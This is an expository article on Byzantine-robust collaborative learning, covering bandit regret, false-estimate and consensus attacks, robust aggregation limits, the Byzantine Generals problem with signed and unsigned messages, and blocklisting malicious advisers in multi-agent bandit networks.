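# Malicious participants in collaborative learning: attacks on estimates, attacks on consensus, and how many can be tolerated

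## Learning together from rewards, and the two places a malicious participant can attack

In collaborative learning, several participants estimate the same unknown quantities and pool their results. The participants may be phones that train one shared model, sensors along a road, or suppliers who try out the same products on different customers. Pooling gives each participant a better estimate than it could reach alone, if the others report honestly. A participant who may depart from the agreed procedure in any way is called *malicious*, or *Byzantine*. In *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019) include participants who inject false data, participants who collude, and machines that merely malfunction. They distinguish these participants, which keep sending messages, from machines that crash and stop sending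 them.

### Bandits, regret and the value of pooling

The multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is the simplest problem in which a learner must gather data and act on them at the same time. The learner faces K arms, each with a fixed but unknown mean reward. In each of T rounds, it pulls one arm and receives a noisy reward from that arm only. *Decentralized Blockchain-based Robust Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (Xu and Klabjan, 2024) gives the example of a manufacturer of smart-home devices who wants to know which device engages consumers most. The suppliers are the participants, the devices are the arms, and the reward is some measure of engagement.

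The usual measure of failure is *regret*, the reward lost over the T rounds compared with always pulling the best arm. The *gap* Δ of an arm is the best arm's mean reward minus its own, so regret is the sum, over all arms, of the gap times the number of pulls. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, a second gives 1 with probability 0.4, and both otherwise give 0. The second arm's gap is 0.2, so a learner who pulls it 50 times has a regret of 10. The rewards the learner happens to receive on those pulls don't change the regret, because the definition uses mean rewards. When some participants are malicious, Xu and Klabjan count only the regret of the honest ones.

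A learner who always pulled the arm with the best average so far could settle on a bad arm after a few lucky pulls. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, guards against this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In the version that *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) sets out, the learner pulls each arm once and from then on pulls the arm with the highest score

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

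where t is the current round and n is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. The bonus is large for a neglected arm and shrinks as pulls accumulate.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly larger bonus, with ln(T²/δ) in place of ln t, where δ is a small permitted probability of error. Its proof shows why the learner eventually stops pulling a bad arm. After more than 8 ln(T²/δ)/Δ² pulls, the arm's bonus is smaller than half the gap. With high probability, the arm's average exceeds its true mean by at most one bonus, so its score exceeds its true mean by less than the gap and stays below the best arm's true mean. The best arm's score is above that mean, also with high probability, so the learner picks it over the bad arm. Each pull of a bad arm adds Δ to expected regret, and ruling the arm out takes on the order of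 1/Δ² pulls, so it contributes regret proportional to 1/Δ. Total expected regret is at most 10 ln(T²/δ) times the sum of 1/Δ over the worse arms. This bound grows only logarithmically with T, and no algorithm can improve on logarithmic growth by more than a constant factor.

Pooling results makes it easier to tell which of the two arms above is better. A learner who has pulled each arm five times will see the worse arm ahead about 17 times in 100 and a tie another 20 times. For example, if it has had two successes on the better arm and three on the worse, the averages are 0.4 and 0.6. The bonus at t = 10 is 0.96 for both, so the scores are 1.36 and 1.56, and it pulls the wrong arm next. If five participants with five pulls of each arm combine their results, they have 25 pulls per arm. The worse arm then comes out ahead only about 6 times in 100, and the bonus at the same t falls to 0.43.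 The error of an average over n pulls is on the order of 1/√n, as Chen and colleagues note, so five times the data cuts it by a factor of about 2.2. The participants also share the exploration, since the group needs roughly as many pulls of the worse arm as one learner would need alone. All this assumes that each arm has the same average reward for everyone. Otherwise, an honest participant with unusual customers will look much like one who is lying about its results.

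### One round, step by step

Xu and Klabjan's system keeps the group's shared record on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold in common and none can rewrite alone. In each round, every participant pulls an arm and reports its *local estimators*, the average rewards from its own pulls, to the *validators*, the participants assigned to combine reports in that round. Each validator decides which reports to trust. One validator, the *commander*, then proposes a result, and the others exchange messages to find out whether they all hold the same one. If they do, and the result passes an automatic check, the participants receive their rewards and the new *global estimators*, the combined estimates for each arm. They then update their records, and an honest participant uses the global estimators in its UCB scores for the next round.

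In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner receives a reward as soon as it pulls an arm. Here, the members receive rewards only after they reach agreement, and if they fail to agree, nobody receives anything. Designs in which a single trusted server combines the reports don't require the members to agree, so there is no agreement for a malicious member to disrupt.

In an *estimator attack*, a participant follows the procedure but reports a false estimate. In a *consensus attack*, a validator or the commander sends conflicting messages or votes falsely when the validators try to agree. The same participant can do both in one round, because someone who reports estimates may also be selected as a validator. Xu and Klabjan distinguish participants who attack only the estimates, those who attack the agreement, and those who do both, and some of their results depend on how many belong to each class.

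### Five participants

Suppose five participants estimate the value of the arm worth 0.4. Four are honest and report 0.38, 0.39, 0.41 and 0.42, and the fifth reports 0.9. The average of all five is 0.50, while the honest reports alone average 0.40. The better arm still ranks first, but the gap Δ that the group sees halves from 0.2 to 0.1. Because the number of pulls needed to rule out an arm grows with 1/Δ², the group will pull the worse arm about four times as often, and each of those pulls still loses 0.2 in expected reward. If the fifth participant also reports 0 for the better arm while the others report 0.6, that arm's average drops to 0.48 and the group prefers the wrong arm. More pulls do not fix this, because they reduce only the honest participants' errors.

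If participants may report any number they like, one attacker can set the average to any value. Yang and colleagues show how to do this for gradients (the directions in which to adjust a model), and the same method works for reward estimates. To make the average of M reports equal some target, the attacker multiplies the target by M and subtracts the sum of the honest reports. A target of 0.7 here requires a report of 5 × 0.7 − 1.6 = 1.9. Validators who know that rewards lie between 0 and 1 would reject that report, and Yang and colleagues point out that a large group forces the attacker to use large, conspicuous values. A range check gives limited protection, though. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) warn in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that false values of moderate size are hard to detect and can still do significant harm.

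Now suppose that all five participants report honestly and act as validators, and that the fifth is also the commander. It should send the other four the same combined value of 0.40, but it sends 0.40 to the first and second and 0.50 to the third and fourth. The four are split evenly, and only the commander's own vote could give either value a majority. (In Xu and Klabjan's system, the commander instead proposes the list of trusted reports from which the validators compute the average, but the split is the same.) The group has no common result to act on, even though every report was honest. Validators can defend themselves by telling one another what the commander sent them, which is the idea behind the signed-message protocol for the Byzantine Generals problem.

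A defence against one of these attacks does little against the other. The third participant has only one value, from the commander, so better averaging would not help it. Agreement would not have helped in the first example, because five validators can all agree on 0.50. Anyone judging a scheme for collaborative learning therefore has to ask what the attacker falsifies, what harm follows, how many attackers the method tolerates, and what evidence they leave.

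### Trimming, the median and the limit of one half

The standard defence against false estimates is to replace the plain average with the median or the trimmed mean. The *median* is the middle report. The *trimmed mean* is the average left after the validators drop the f highest and the f lowest reports, where f is the number of attackers they assume. Trimming works even when validators cannot tell which reports are false. If a false report survives, there are at most f − 1 others, so at least one of the f reports dropped from each end came from an honest participant. The surviving false report therefore falls between two honest ones and can do no more harm than an honest report could.

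The table shows the three rules applied to the arm worth 0.4. The honest reports are 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42. Each attacker reports 0.9 in place of an honest value, either one of the highest or the 0.40.

| Reports | Plain average | Trimmed mean, f = 1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38, 0.39, 0.40, 0.41, 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.38, 0.39, 0.41, 0.42, **0.9** | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
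| 0.38, 0.39, 0.41, **0.9**, **0.9** | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 0.38, 0.39, **0.9**, **0.9**, **0.9** | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The trimmed mean tolerates up to f attackers, where f is a guess made in advance, and fails if there is one more. The median of five reports is the trimmed mean with f = 2, so it tolerates two attackers and fails with three.

Neither rule removes the attackers' influence entirely. Yin and colleagues consider m participants with n observations each, where a share α of the participants is malicious. They show that, for a broad class of well-behaved learning problems, no method can bring the error below the order of α/√n + 1/√(nm). The second term shrinks as the group grows, which is the benefit of pooling. The first term comes from the attackers and stays the same if honest and malicious members join in the same proportion. If one fifth of the participants are malicious,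 the two terms are equal at 25 participants, ignoring constants, and beyond that size new members reduce the error less and less. The trimmed mean attains this bound, and so does the median when each participant has enough data relative to the size of the group.

For a bandit, validators can apply either rule to each arm separately. Gradients with thousands of coordinates are harder to handle. If each coordinate's median is taken separately, the error from false data can grow with the square root of the number of coordinates (Kamath, 2024, *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*).

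Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of false values that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) gives it as 1/n for the plain average of n reports, which is one participant in five here. For the median it is about one half. Rewards in a bandit are bounded between 0 and 1, so breakdown there means that the attackers can choose the estimate within that range. *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026) recalls that a weighted median remains bounded as long as the corrupted values carry less than half of the total weight, however many participants supplied them. If validators give more weight to participants who claim more pulls, an attacker can gain influence by inflating the claim.

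No rule that uses only the reported numbers can guarantee an accurate estimate when half the participants may be lying. Suppose two of four participants report 0.4 for an arm and the other two report 0.9. The arm could be worth 0.4, with the second pair lying, or 0.9, with the first pair lying. The validators receive the same four numbers either way, so the rule gives the same answer in both cases, and in at least one of them that answer is off by 0.25 or more. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) makes the same argument for large datasets in which the false half is a shifted copy of the real half. When less than half of the participants are honest, the attackers can form several groups that each look as plausible as the honest one, as *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) explains. A rule that always answers 0.5 never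 breaks down, but it learns nothing. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) therefore compares only rules whose answer shifts and scales with the data, and among those one half is the best possible breakdown point.

The limit applies to a single answer drawn from the reports alone, and it can be relaxed in two ways. One way is to accept a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. In the example, the list would be 0.4 and 0.9. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) shows that a longer list can bring its best entry as close to the truth as one likes. The other way is to use outside evidence. Charikar and colleagues find that a few verified observations can be used to pick the right entry from such a list, and an honest participant in a bandit always has the rewards from its own pulls as verified observations.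 Evidence about conduct can also help, because if validators can exclude some attackers for what they did during the agreement, the honest participants may again be a majority among those who remain.

### What a signature proves

Evidence of that kind usually rests on digital signatures. Each participant has a *secret key*, which it keeps to itself, and a matching *public key*, which everyone can look up. The participant signs a message by computing a tag from the message and the secret key. Anyone can check the tag against the message and the public key, and the check fails if somebody has altered even one digit. Xu and Klabjan publish the full list of public keys in a fixed order, which ties each signature to one participant.

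They take their signature scheme from 1988 work by Goldwasser and colleagues, which set a strict standard of security. Even an attacker that can obtain signatures on messages it chooses should have no realistic chance of producing a valid signature on a message the key's owner never signed.

If nobody has stolen the secret key, a valid signature proves who sent a message and that it arrived unaltered, but not that the message is true. The fifth participant can sign its report of 0.9 for the arm worth 0.4, and the signature will be valid.

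Signatures therefore help much more against a dishonest commander than against a dishonest reporter. A commander commits *equivocation* if it signs 0.40 for two validators and 0.50 for two others in the same run of a protocol that calls for one value. Once the validators compare the two messages, they can prove the commander was dishonest, because an honest commander could not have signed both by accident and nobody else could have signed them without its key. The false report of 0.9 provides no such proof, because its signature is valid and honest participants also send unusual numbers. An honest participant who has pulled the 0.4 arm only five times will report an average of 0.8 or more about 9 times in 100 by chance.

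## Agreement under attack: the Byzantine Generals problem with and without signatures

In the Byzantine Generals problem, nobody has any data to report, so a traitor can only lie about orders. This makes it the pure case of a consensus attack. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe an army camped around an enemy city, with a general in charge of each division. The generals communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. Some generals are traitors, perhaps including the commander, and traitors may send any messages they like. A solution must guarantee two conditions whatever the traitors do:

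- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

Lieutenants can guarantee agreement by always retreating, or obedience by doing whatever the commander tells them, but it is difficult to guarantee both. Lamport and colleagues had in mind computer systems in which several processors vote on a result and a faulty sensor may send each processor a different reading. In collaborative learning, the commander is the validator who proposes a value, and the lieutenants are the other validators.

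### Three generals and one traitor

Suppose first that messages are *oral*, meaning unsigned. A general knows who delivered each message but has no proof of what anyone said to somebody else. One of the three generals is a traitor, and the order is either "attack" or "retreat".

If the commander is loyal, both lieutenants receive "attack". Lieutenant 2, the traitor, tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 must still attack, because the commander is loyal.

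If the commander is the traitor, he can send "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. Each lieutenant truthfully tells the other what the commander said. Lieutenant 1 has the same two messages as before, so he must attack again. Lieutenant 2 has "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from Lieutenant 1, which is also what he would have if the commander were loyal and Lieutenant 1 were lying, so he must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants do opposite things, which violates the first condition.

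Exchanging more messages does not make agreement possible here. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such algorithms often go wrong, but *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement* (Katz, 2021) gives a proof that covers any number of rounds. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a working protocol exists with orders 0 and 1. It then connects four computers in a ring, running these programs in order: the commander's program with order 0, Lieutenant 1's program, Lieutenant 2's program, and another copy of the commander's program with order 1. Each program treats its two neighbours as the other two generals.

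The two lieutenants cannot distinguish this from a real run in which a traitorous commander operates both copies, so they must reach the same decision. Lieutenant 1 and the copy with order 0 cannot distinguish it from a run in which a traitorous Lieutenant 2 simulates everything else, so Lieutenant 1 must choose 0. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must choose 1. No protocol can satisfy all three requirements. The proof relies on a traitor being able to simulate a loyal general, which signatures prevent.

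### Why unsigned messages need more than two thirds loyal

The impossibility result for three generals extends to larger groups. Suppose some procedure let 3m generals reach agreement despite m traitors. Three generals could then use it, each simulating m of the larger group. One traitor among the three would control at most m simulated generals, which the procedure can handle, so the three-general problem would have a solution. Since it has none, n generals can tolerate m traitors only if n is at least 3m + 1. Five validators can tolerate one traitor, and it takes seven to tolerate two.

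The same limit applies when participants who exchange estimates need only settle on nearly equal values, as Lamport and colleagues show. In their version, the commander names a time of attack, and loyal lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time he named. If three generals could manage this with one traitor, the commander could send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant who settled on a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the other had not made one. Two loyal lieutenants' times would differ by at most ten minutes, so they could never make opposite decisions. They would therefore have solved the exact problem, which is impossible.

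With four generals and one traitor, one exchange of reports among the lieutenants is enough to reach agreement. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander sent him, then takes the majority of his three values, or retreats if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 3 lies, Lieutenants 1 and 2 each have two true values and one false one, so both follow the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three values, so they make the same choice.

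Lamport and colleagues call the general version OM(m), for "oral messages". To tolerate more traitors, each lieutenant passes on the commander's value by acting as commander in a smaller run of the same algorithm. The number of messages grows quickly. The last round alone takes 6 messages for four generals and one traitor, 120 for seven generals and two traitors, and 3,024 for ten generals and three traitors.

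Random choices do not remove the one-third limit. According to *Byzantine Agreement is Impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019), a post on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts, the limit also applies to protocols that accept a small constant probability of error.

### Signed orders, round by round

The signed-message algorithm, SM(m), tolerates up to m traitors in a group of any size. The validators in Xu and Klabjan's blockchain bandit use it. The commander signs an order and sends it to every lieutenant. A lieutenant who receives an order for the first time records it, adds his own signature and forwards it to everyone who has not yet signed it. After m + 1 rounds, the lieutenants all apply the same rule to the orders they have recorded. They obey the order if there is only one, and otherwise they can use a default such as "retreat".

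If the fifth of the five validators from earlier is the commander and the only malicious one, then m = 1. In round 1, the commander signs 0.40 for the first and second validators and 0.50 for the third and fourth. In round 2, each of the four countersigns the value it received and forwards it. The first validator, which already has 0.40, now receives 0.50 with the commander's signature. The other three also receive the value they were missing, so all four have both values. They apply the same rule and reject both, so they still agree.

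The third validator's report is enough to prove that the commander lied, because it carries the commander's signature on a second value. Anyone can check this evidence, even afterwards. With oral messages, the first validator could not have told from that report alone whether the commander or the third validator had lied.

Now suppose the fourth validator is the commander's accomplice. The commander signs 0.40 for the first three validators and gives a signed 0.50 to the accomplice alone. In round 2, the accomplice forwards the 0.50 only to the first validator. If the procedure stopped there, the first validator would have two values and the other honest validators only one, and they would disagree. But with two traitors the group must run SM(2), which has a third round, in which the first validator forwards the 0.50 to everyone else.

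The accomplice might instead hold the 0.50 back until round 3. To prevent this, a validator accepts a value in round k only if it carries k different signatures, a rule that Dolev and Strong (1982) state in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*. In round 3 the 0.50 would need three signatures, but the two traitors have only two keys. The third signature would have to come from an honest validator, who would already have forwarded the value to everyone.

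The same argument works for any m. A value that first reaches somebody in round m + 1 carries m + 1 signatures, and at least one belongs to an honest participant who has already passed it on. All honest participants therefore finish with the same set of values. If the commander is honest, that set contains only the commander's value, because nobody else can forge the commander's signature.

SM(m) does not need an honest majority because it does not count votes. One honest participant with a conflicting order can inform all the others, however many traitors deny having seen it. The only limit Lamport and colleagues note is that the problem is trivial with fewer than m + 2 generals, since agreement requires at least two loyal ones. In a group of five, SM(3) tolerates three traitors and takes four rounds.

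The guarantee depends on several conditions. All participants must hold the same list of public keys, as Katz stresses. Messages between honest participants must arrive, and everyone must know how long to wait before treating a message as unsent. If the group runs the algorithm repeatedly, as a learning group does, each value also needs a sequence number, according to Lamport and colleagues. Otherwise a traitor could take a value that an honest commander signed in round 40 and replay it in round 100, and the commander would seem to have sent conflicting values.

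### The price in rounds and messages

Dolev and Strong prove that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement in fewer than m + 1 rounds if at least two participants are honest. The bound holds even with signatures, and even if the faulty participants' only misbehavior is failing to pass messages on.

The proof is by contradiction, assuming that m rounds are enough. It starts from a run in which everyone is honest and the commander sends some value, then changes one message at a time until the commander sends nothing. At each step, at least one honest participant receives the same messages as before and so makes the same decision, and the other honest participants must agree with it. Starting from a different value leads to the same final run, so the group would have to decide on both values there.

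Signatures also reduce the number of messages. Two conflicting values are enough to show that the commander is faulty, so a participant never needs to forward a third, and the number of messages grows with n² instead of exponentially. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) proves that every non-trivial form of deterministic agreement needs a number of messages that grows at least with m². If a fixed share of the group may be malicious, m² grows in proportion to n², so the number of messages cannot be reduced much further. A learning group that has to agree in every round needs this many messages each round.

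Randomised protocols can be much faster on average. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* describes signed protocols for groups with a bare honest majority. Whatever the size of the group, they take an expected 10 rounds if the attacker chooses in advance whom to corrupt and 16 if it chooses as the protocol runs. Efron (2026), in *Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary*, shows that this speed is impossible against an attacker who sees everything, including any secret keys. The expected number of rounds is then at least of the order of m²/(n log n), which is nearly proportional to n when the attacker controls a fixed share of the group.

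### One third, one half or any number

The number of traitors that Byzantine agreement can tolerate with signatures depends on the task, so correct accounts often seem to contradict one another. Lamport and colleagues say that any number can be tolerated in one task, while Dufay and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI*, put the limit just below one half for another.

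Lamport and colleagues study *broadcast*, in which one commander has a value and the others must accept the same one. Dufay and Wattenhofer study agreement among participants who each start with their own value. Usually, if all honest participants start with the same value, the group must choose it.

Civit and colleagues show why that requirement needs an honest majority even with signatures. As with false estimates, the problem arises when the group is evenly split. If two of four participants start with 0.40 and two with 0.50, either pair could be lying, and the group would have to choose 0.50 if the first pair is malicious and 0.40 if the second is. A malicious pair can follow the protocol and lie only about its starting value, so the signed messages are the same in both cases. Katz explains that when fewer than half are malicious, the group can solve the problem by having each participant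 broadcast its value and everyone take the majority.

All of these results assume a known limit on how long messages take. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studies networks where a limit exists but nobody knows it, or where a known limit holds only from some unknown time onwards. In such networks, agreement requires more than two thirds of the participants to be honest, with or without signatures.

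Their argument can be illustrated with three participants, A, B and C, one of whom may be malicious. If A and B both start with 0.40 and hear nothing from C, they must eventually choose 0.40 without C, which may have crashed. Likewise, if B and C both start with 0.50 and hear nothing from A, they must eventually choose 0.50. Suppose now that A and C are honest but messages between them are very slow. The malicious B behaves towards A as if it had started with 0.40 and towards C as if it had started with 0.50. A chooses 0.40 and C chooses 0.50 before either hears from the other. A and C can prove B's guilt by comparing its signed messages, but only after they have chosen different values.

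A fourth participant makes the problem solvable, because the group can require three confirmations before anyone decides. Any two sets of three participants share at least two members, and at least one of them is honest. An honest participant does not confirm two values in the same vote, so only one value can collect three confirmations.

The table gives the limits for deterministic protocols.

| Task | Limit on message delays | Signatures | Malicious participants tolerated | In a group of ten |
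|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept one commander's value | Known | No | Fewer than one third | 3 |
| Accept one commander's value | Known | Yes | Any number | Any number |
| Agree when each has a value | Known | No | Fewer than one third | 3 |
| Agree when each has a value | Known | Yes | Fewer than one half | 4 |
| Agree when each has a value | Unknown, or holds only eventually | Yes or no | Fewer than one third | 3 |

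If delays are never bounded, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement when even one participant may crash, a result Dwork and colleagues cite from earlier work.

### Agreement on a false value

A group can meet both of the generals' conditions and still act on a false value. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their algorithms guarantee only that all processors use the same value. If the fifth participant signs 0.9 for the arm worth 0.4 and sends it to everybody, SM(m) works correctly and every honest participant records 0.9.

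The usual requirement for agreement gives little protection when the values are measurements. It applies only when all honest participants start with exactly the same value, and averages from separate pulls rarely coincide. If the honest participants have 0.38, 0.39, 0.41 and 0.42, the requirement doesn't apply and the group may choose 0.9. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (2024) makes this point about temperature readings. No protocol can guarantee that the result is some honest participant's value when the set of possible values is large compared with the group. A weaker requirement lets the group choose either an honest participant's value or a special symbol meaning "no value".

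Blockchains usually require instead that the chosen value pass a public check. Civit and colleagues give the example of a transaction that must carry its issuer's valid signature. This excludes malformed entries, but a signed report of 0.9 would pass any check that requires only a valid signature and a number between 0 and 1.

To guard against false values as well, a group can combine agreement with the robust averages described earlier. Each participant broadcasts its report so that everyone has the same list, and everyone then takes the median. Lamport and colleagues start from the same plan: the generals first make sure they all have the same information, then combine it by a method that a few traitors cannot sway. With signatures and a known limit on delays, every honest participant gets the same list however many others are malicious, but the median still needs an honest majority.

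## False recommendations and false estimates in bandit networks without a server

In a bandit network without a server, each participant can ask a few others for advice, decide whom to believe, and pull whichever arm it likes. The participants do not need a common result, and nobody combines their reports or holds a vote, so a malicious participant has no agreement to disrupt and can only send false reports. The harm from these reports depends on what the participants send one another and what an honest participant can check for itself.

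### How one bad adviser cancels the gain

*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) studies a network in which n honest and m malicious participants face the same K arms. The examples are a restaurant review site with spammers among its users, and a set of machines that choose advertisements, some of which break down. Now and then one participant asks another for its best arm and receives only the arm's name, without any numbers.

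They start from an algorithm that Chawla and colleagues designed for honest groups, in which participants divide up the exploration. Each of the n participants permanently keeps about K/n of the K arms, plus two places for arms that others recommend. With 100 arms and 25 participants, each keeps four arms permanently and has six in play at any time. During a phase, it applies the UCB rule to those six only. At the end of the phase, it asks a random participant which arm it has pulled most. If that arm is new to the one asking, it replaces the worse of the two temporary arms.

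Some participant has the best arm in its permanent set. That participant eventually recognises the arm and recommends it, and the recommendation spreads to everyone. Each participant then explores only its own few arms, and its regret grows as (K/n) ln T/Δ, compared with regret of order K ln T/Δ for a participant that plays alone.

A single malicious participant can cancel this gain by recommending arms at random. In any phase, an honest participant has at least a 1/(nK) chance of asking the malicious one and receiving a particular bad arm. This bound is 1 in 2,500 in the example, but over a long enough run the honest participant receives every bad arm repeatedly. An arm's UCB bonus grows while the arm is out of play, so a bad arm that comes back gets more pulls. The honest participant ends up pulling every bad arm on the order of ln T/Δ² times, as it would alone. Vial and colleagues prove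 that this happens however many honest participants there are.

Honest participants in this network judge arms only by the rewards from their own pulls, so the attacker cannot make a bad arm look good to them and can only make them waste pulls.

### Blocking bad advisers for longer and longer

An honest participant tests every recommendation, so it can also judge the adviser. In Vial and colleagues' scheme, each participant keeps a blocklist of others it will not ask for recommendations. A participant blocks an adviser if the recommended arm is not the one the participant pulls most in the next phase. A block that starts in phase j lasts until phase j^η, where η is a constant greater than 1.

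Suppose η = 2 and a recommended arm performs poorly in phase 10. The participant then blocks the adviser through phase 100. If the adviser recommends another bad arm at the first opportunity, that arm performs poorly in phase 102, and the participant blocks the adviser through phase 10,404. In the experiments, phase j ends at round j², so a run of a million rounds has 1,000 phases and ends before the second block does. From phase 10 onwards, this adviser can therefore pass on only two bad arms to this participant.

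The early blocks have to be short because honest participants also give bad advice at first. An honest adviser may not have a good arm yet, may misjudge the arms it has, or may recommend a good arm that then does badly by chance. If blocks were permanent, a few unlucky rewards could cut off the only participant who knows the best arm. Vial and colleagues compare choosing an adviser to a second bandit problem, in which a participant must keep giving apparently bad advisers another chance, but less and less often.

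### Why the limit depends on the number of arms

Once everyone has found the best arm, any bad recommendation leads to a block. With η = 2, a malicious participant can then succeed at about rounds T^(1/K), T^(2/K), T^(4/K) and so on, or about log₂ K times by round T. With 100 arms, that is six or seven times, regardless of T. Before round T^(1/K), the attackers may bring every bad arm back into play. But exploring K arms for so short a time adds only about K ln(T^(1/K))/Δ = ln T/Δ to the regret, about as much as exploring a single bad arm over all T rounds.

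Each attacker therefore adds a limited number of arms to the K/n that an honest participant explores anyway. A tighter version of the argument removes the factor log₂ K. If all bad arms have the same gap Δ and each participant keeps S permanent arms, the bound that Vial and colleagues prove becomes

regret ≤ 4c · min{ (2η − 1)/(η − 1) · (m + 2) + S + 1, K − 1 } · ln T/Δ + a term that does not grow with T,

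where c is a constant in the UCB bonus. The first entry in the brackets is the number of arms the participant effectively explores when it collaborates, and the second is the number it would explore alone.

With 100 arms, 25 honest participants with four permanent arms each, ten malicious participants and η = 2, the first entry is 3 × 12 + 5 = 41, compared with 99 for playing alone. Ignoring constants, Vial and colleagues give m < K(1 − 1/n) as the condition for a gain, which here means fewer than 96 malicious participants. With the constants in their bound, there is a gain only up to 29 malicious participants, which is still more than the 25 honest ones.

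The bound allows the attackers to outnumber the honest participants many times over. With 10,000 arms, ten honest participants and 1,000 malicious ones, the first entry is about 4,000, well below 9,999. The limit of one half for robust averages applies to answers drawn from reports alone. Here the participants draw their answer from their own rewards and use the reports only as suggestions of which arms to try, so that limit does not apply. But with ten arms and ten attackers, the suggestions would be worthless, since testing them takes as many pulls as testing every arm.

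The network may need a long time to reach this stage, because the term that doesn't grow with T still grows with m. At least one honest participant must also have the best arm in its permanent set from the start. If participants draw these sets at random, they can only choose a suitable size if they know roughly how many of them are honest. Vial and colleagues suspect that regret must grow in proportion to m, because a malicious participant can behave honestly until late in the run.

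The main simulation has 25 honest and 10 malicious participants and 100 arms. The best arm has a mean reward of 0.95, the second 0.85, and the rest have random values below that. Some attackers recommend random arms. Others know everything and recommend whichever inactive bad arm the recipient has pulled least. Averaged over 50 runs, the algorithm has less than half as much regret with blocking as without it. Its regret with blocking is closer to that of participants who know in advance whom to block than to that of participants who play alone. A test with film ratings from the MovieLens dataset and 15 malicious participants gives similar results.

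A blocklist is a private and temporary suspicion. It may include honest participants, and it gives its owner nothing to show to anyone else.

### When honest participants block one another

Until now, everyone could contact everyone, so the participant with the best arm could tell the others directly. In *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs*, Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2022) consider networks where participants can contact only their neighbours. News of the best arm must then pass through intermediaries, and a block anywhere along the way can stop it.

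In one constructed attack, the honest participants stand in a line and share one malicious neighbour. With eight honest participants, the network has eight arms: the best one, three mediocre ones and four worthless ones. Participants 5 to 8 know only worthless arms at first. At phase 256, the attacker recommends a mediocre arm to participant 6. In the next phase, participant 6 asks participant 5, which honestly recommends a worthless arm because it knows nothing better. Participant 6 prefers the mediocre arm and blocks participant 5 until phase 258², or 66,564.

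As that block ends, the attacker recommends a slightly better mediocre arm to participant 7. Participant 6's advice then looks poor to participant 7, which blocks participant 6 until phase 66,566², about 4.4 billion. The best arm moves down the line, but each time it reaches a participant, the next one has just blocked that participant. Nobody blocks the attacker, because the rest of the time it recommends only arms that the recipient already has and is about to pull most.

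The attack works by giving good advice, which makes honest neighbours look bad in comparison. It depends on who happens to ask whom, but the expected delay still grows doubly exponentially with the length of the line. During this delay, the last participant loses reward in almost every round.

The remedy is a second condition for blocking. A participant blocks an adviser only if the recommended arm does badly and its own favourite has not changed recently. Participant 6 had only just switched to the mediocre arm, so it would not have blocked participant 5. As long as the honest participants form a connected network among themselves, Vial and colleagues show that this rule gives participant i a regret of the order of

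(K/n + d) ln T/Δ + a term that does not grow with T,

where d is the number of i's own neighbours who are malicious. Attackers elsewhere in the network can delay the spread of the best arm, but they don't affect the rate at which i's regret grows in the long run.

Vial and colleagues also test both rules on random networks. The old blocking rule can do worse than no blocking when each pair of participants has a one-in-two chance of a link, and worse than playing alone when that chance is one in four. The new rule has lower regret than the algorithm without blocking at every density they tried, and on average it beats the old rule except in the densest networks.

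### Sharing estimates instead of recommendations

An arm's name carries little information. In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Zhu, Koppel and colleagues, 2023), each participant explores all the arms itself and instead tells its neighbours, in every round, how often it has pulled each arm and the average reward. Sharing these numbers makes the estimates more precise, so everyone can abandon bad arms sooner.

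The danger is also greater, because a false average enters directly into the listener's estimate. Zhu and colleagues assume that at most f of any participant's neighbours are malicious and that honest participants know f. A malicious participant may send different numbers to different neighbours. For each arm, an honest participant handles the reports as follows:

1. It drops every neighbour that has pulled the arm much less often than it has itself. A neighbour stays if its count, multiplied by a constant κ between 1 and 2, is at least the participant's own count.
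2. If more than 2f neighbours remain, it drops the f highest and the f lowest averages. If 2f or fewer remain, it ignores them all.
3. It takes the plain average of its own result and the surviving reports, and uses this in its UCB score.

The first filter is necessary because an average over a few pulls is unreliable even when it is reported honestly. The count is ignored after that and every surviving report gets equal weight, so an attacker that claims a million pulls passes the filter but gains no extra influence on the average.

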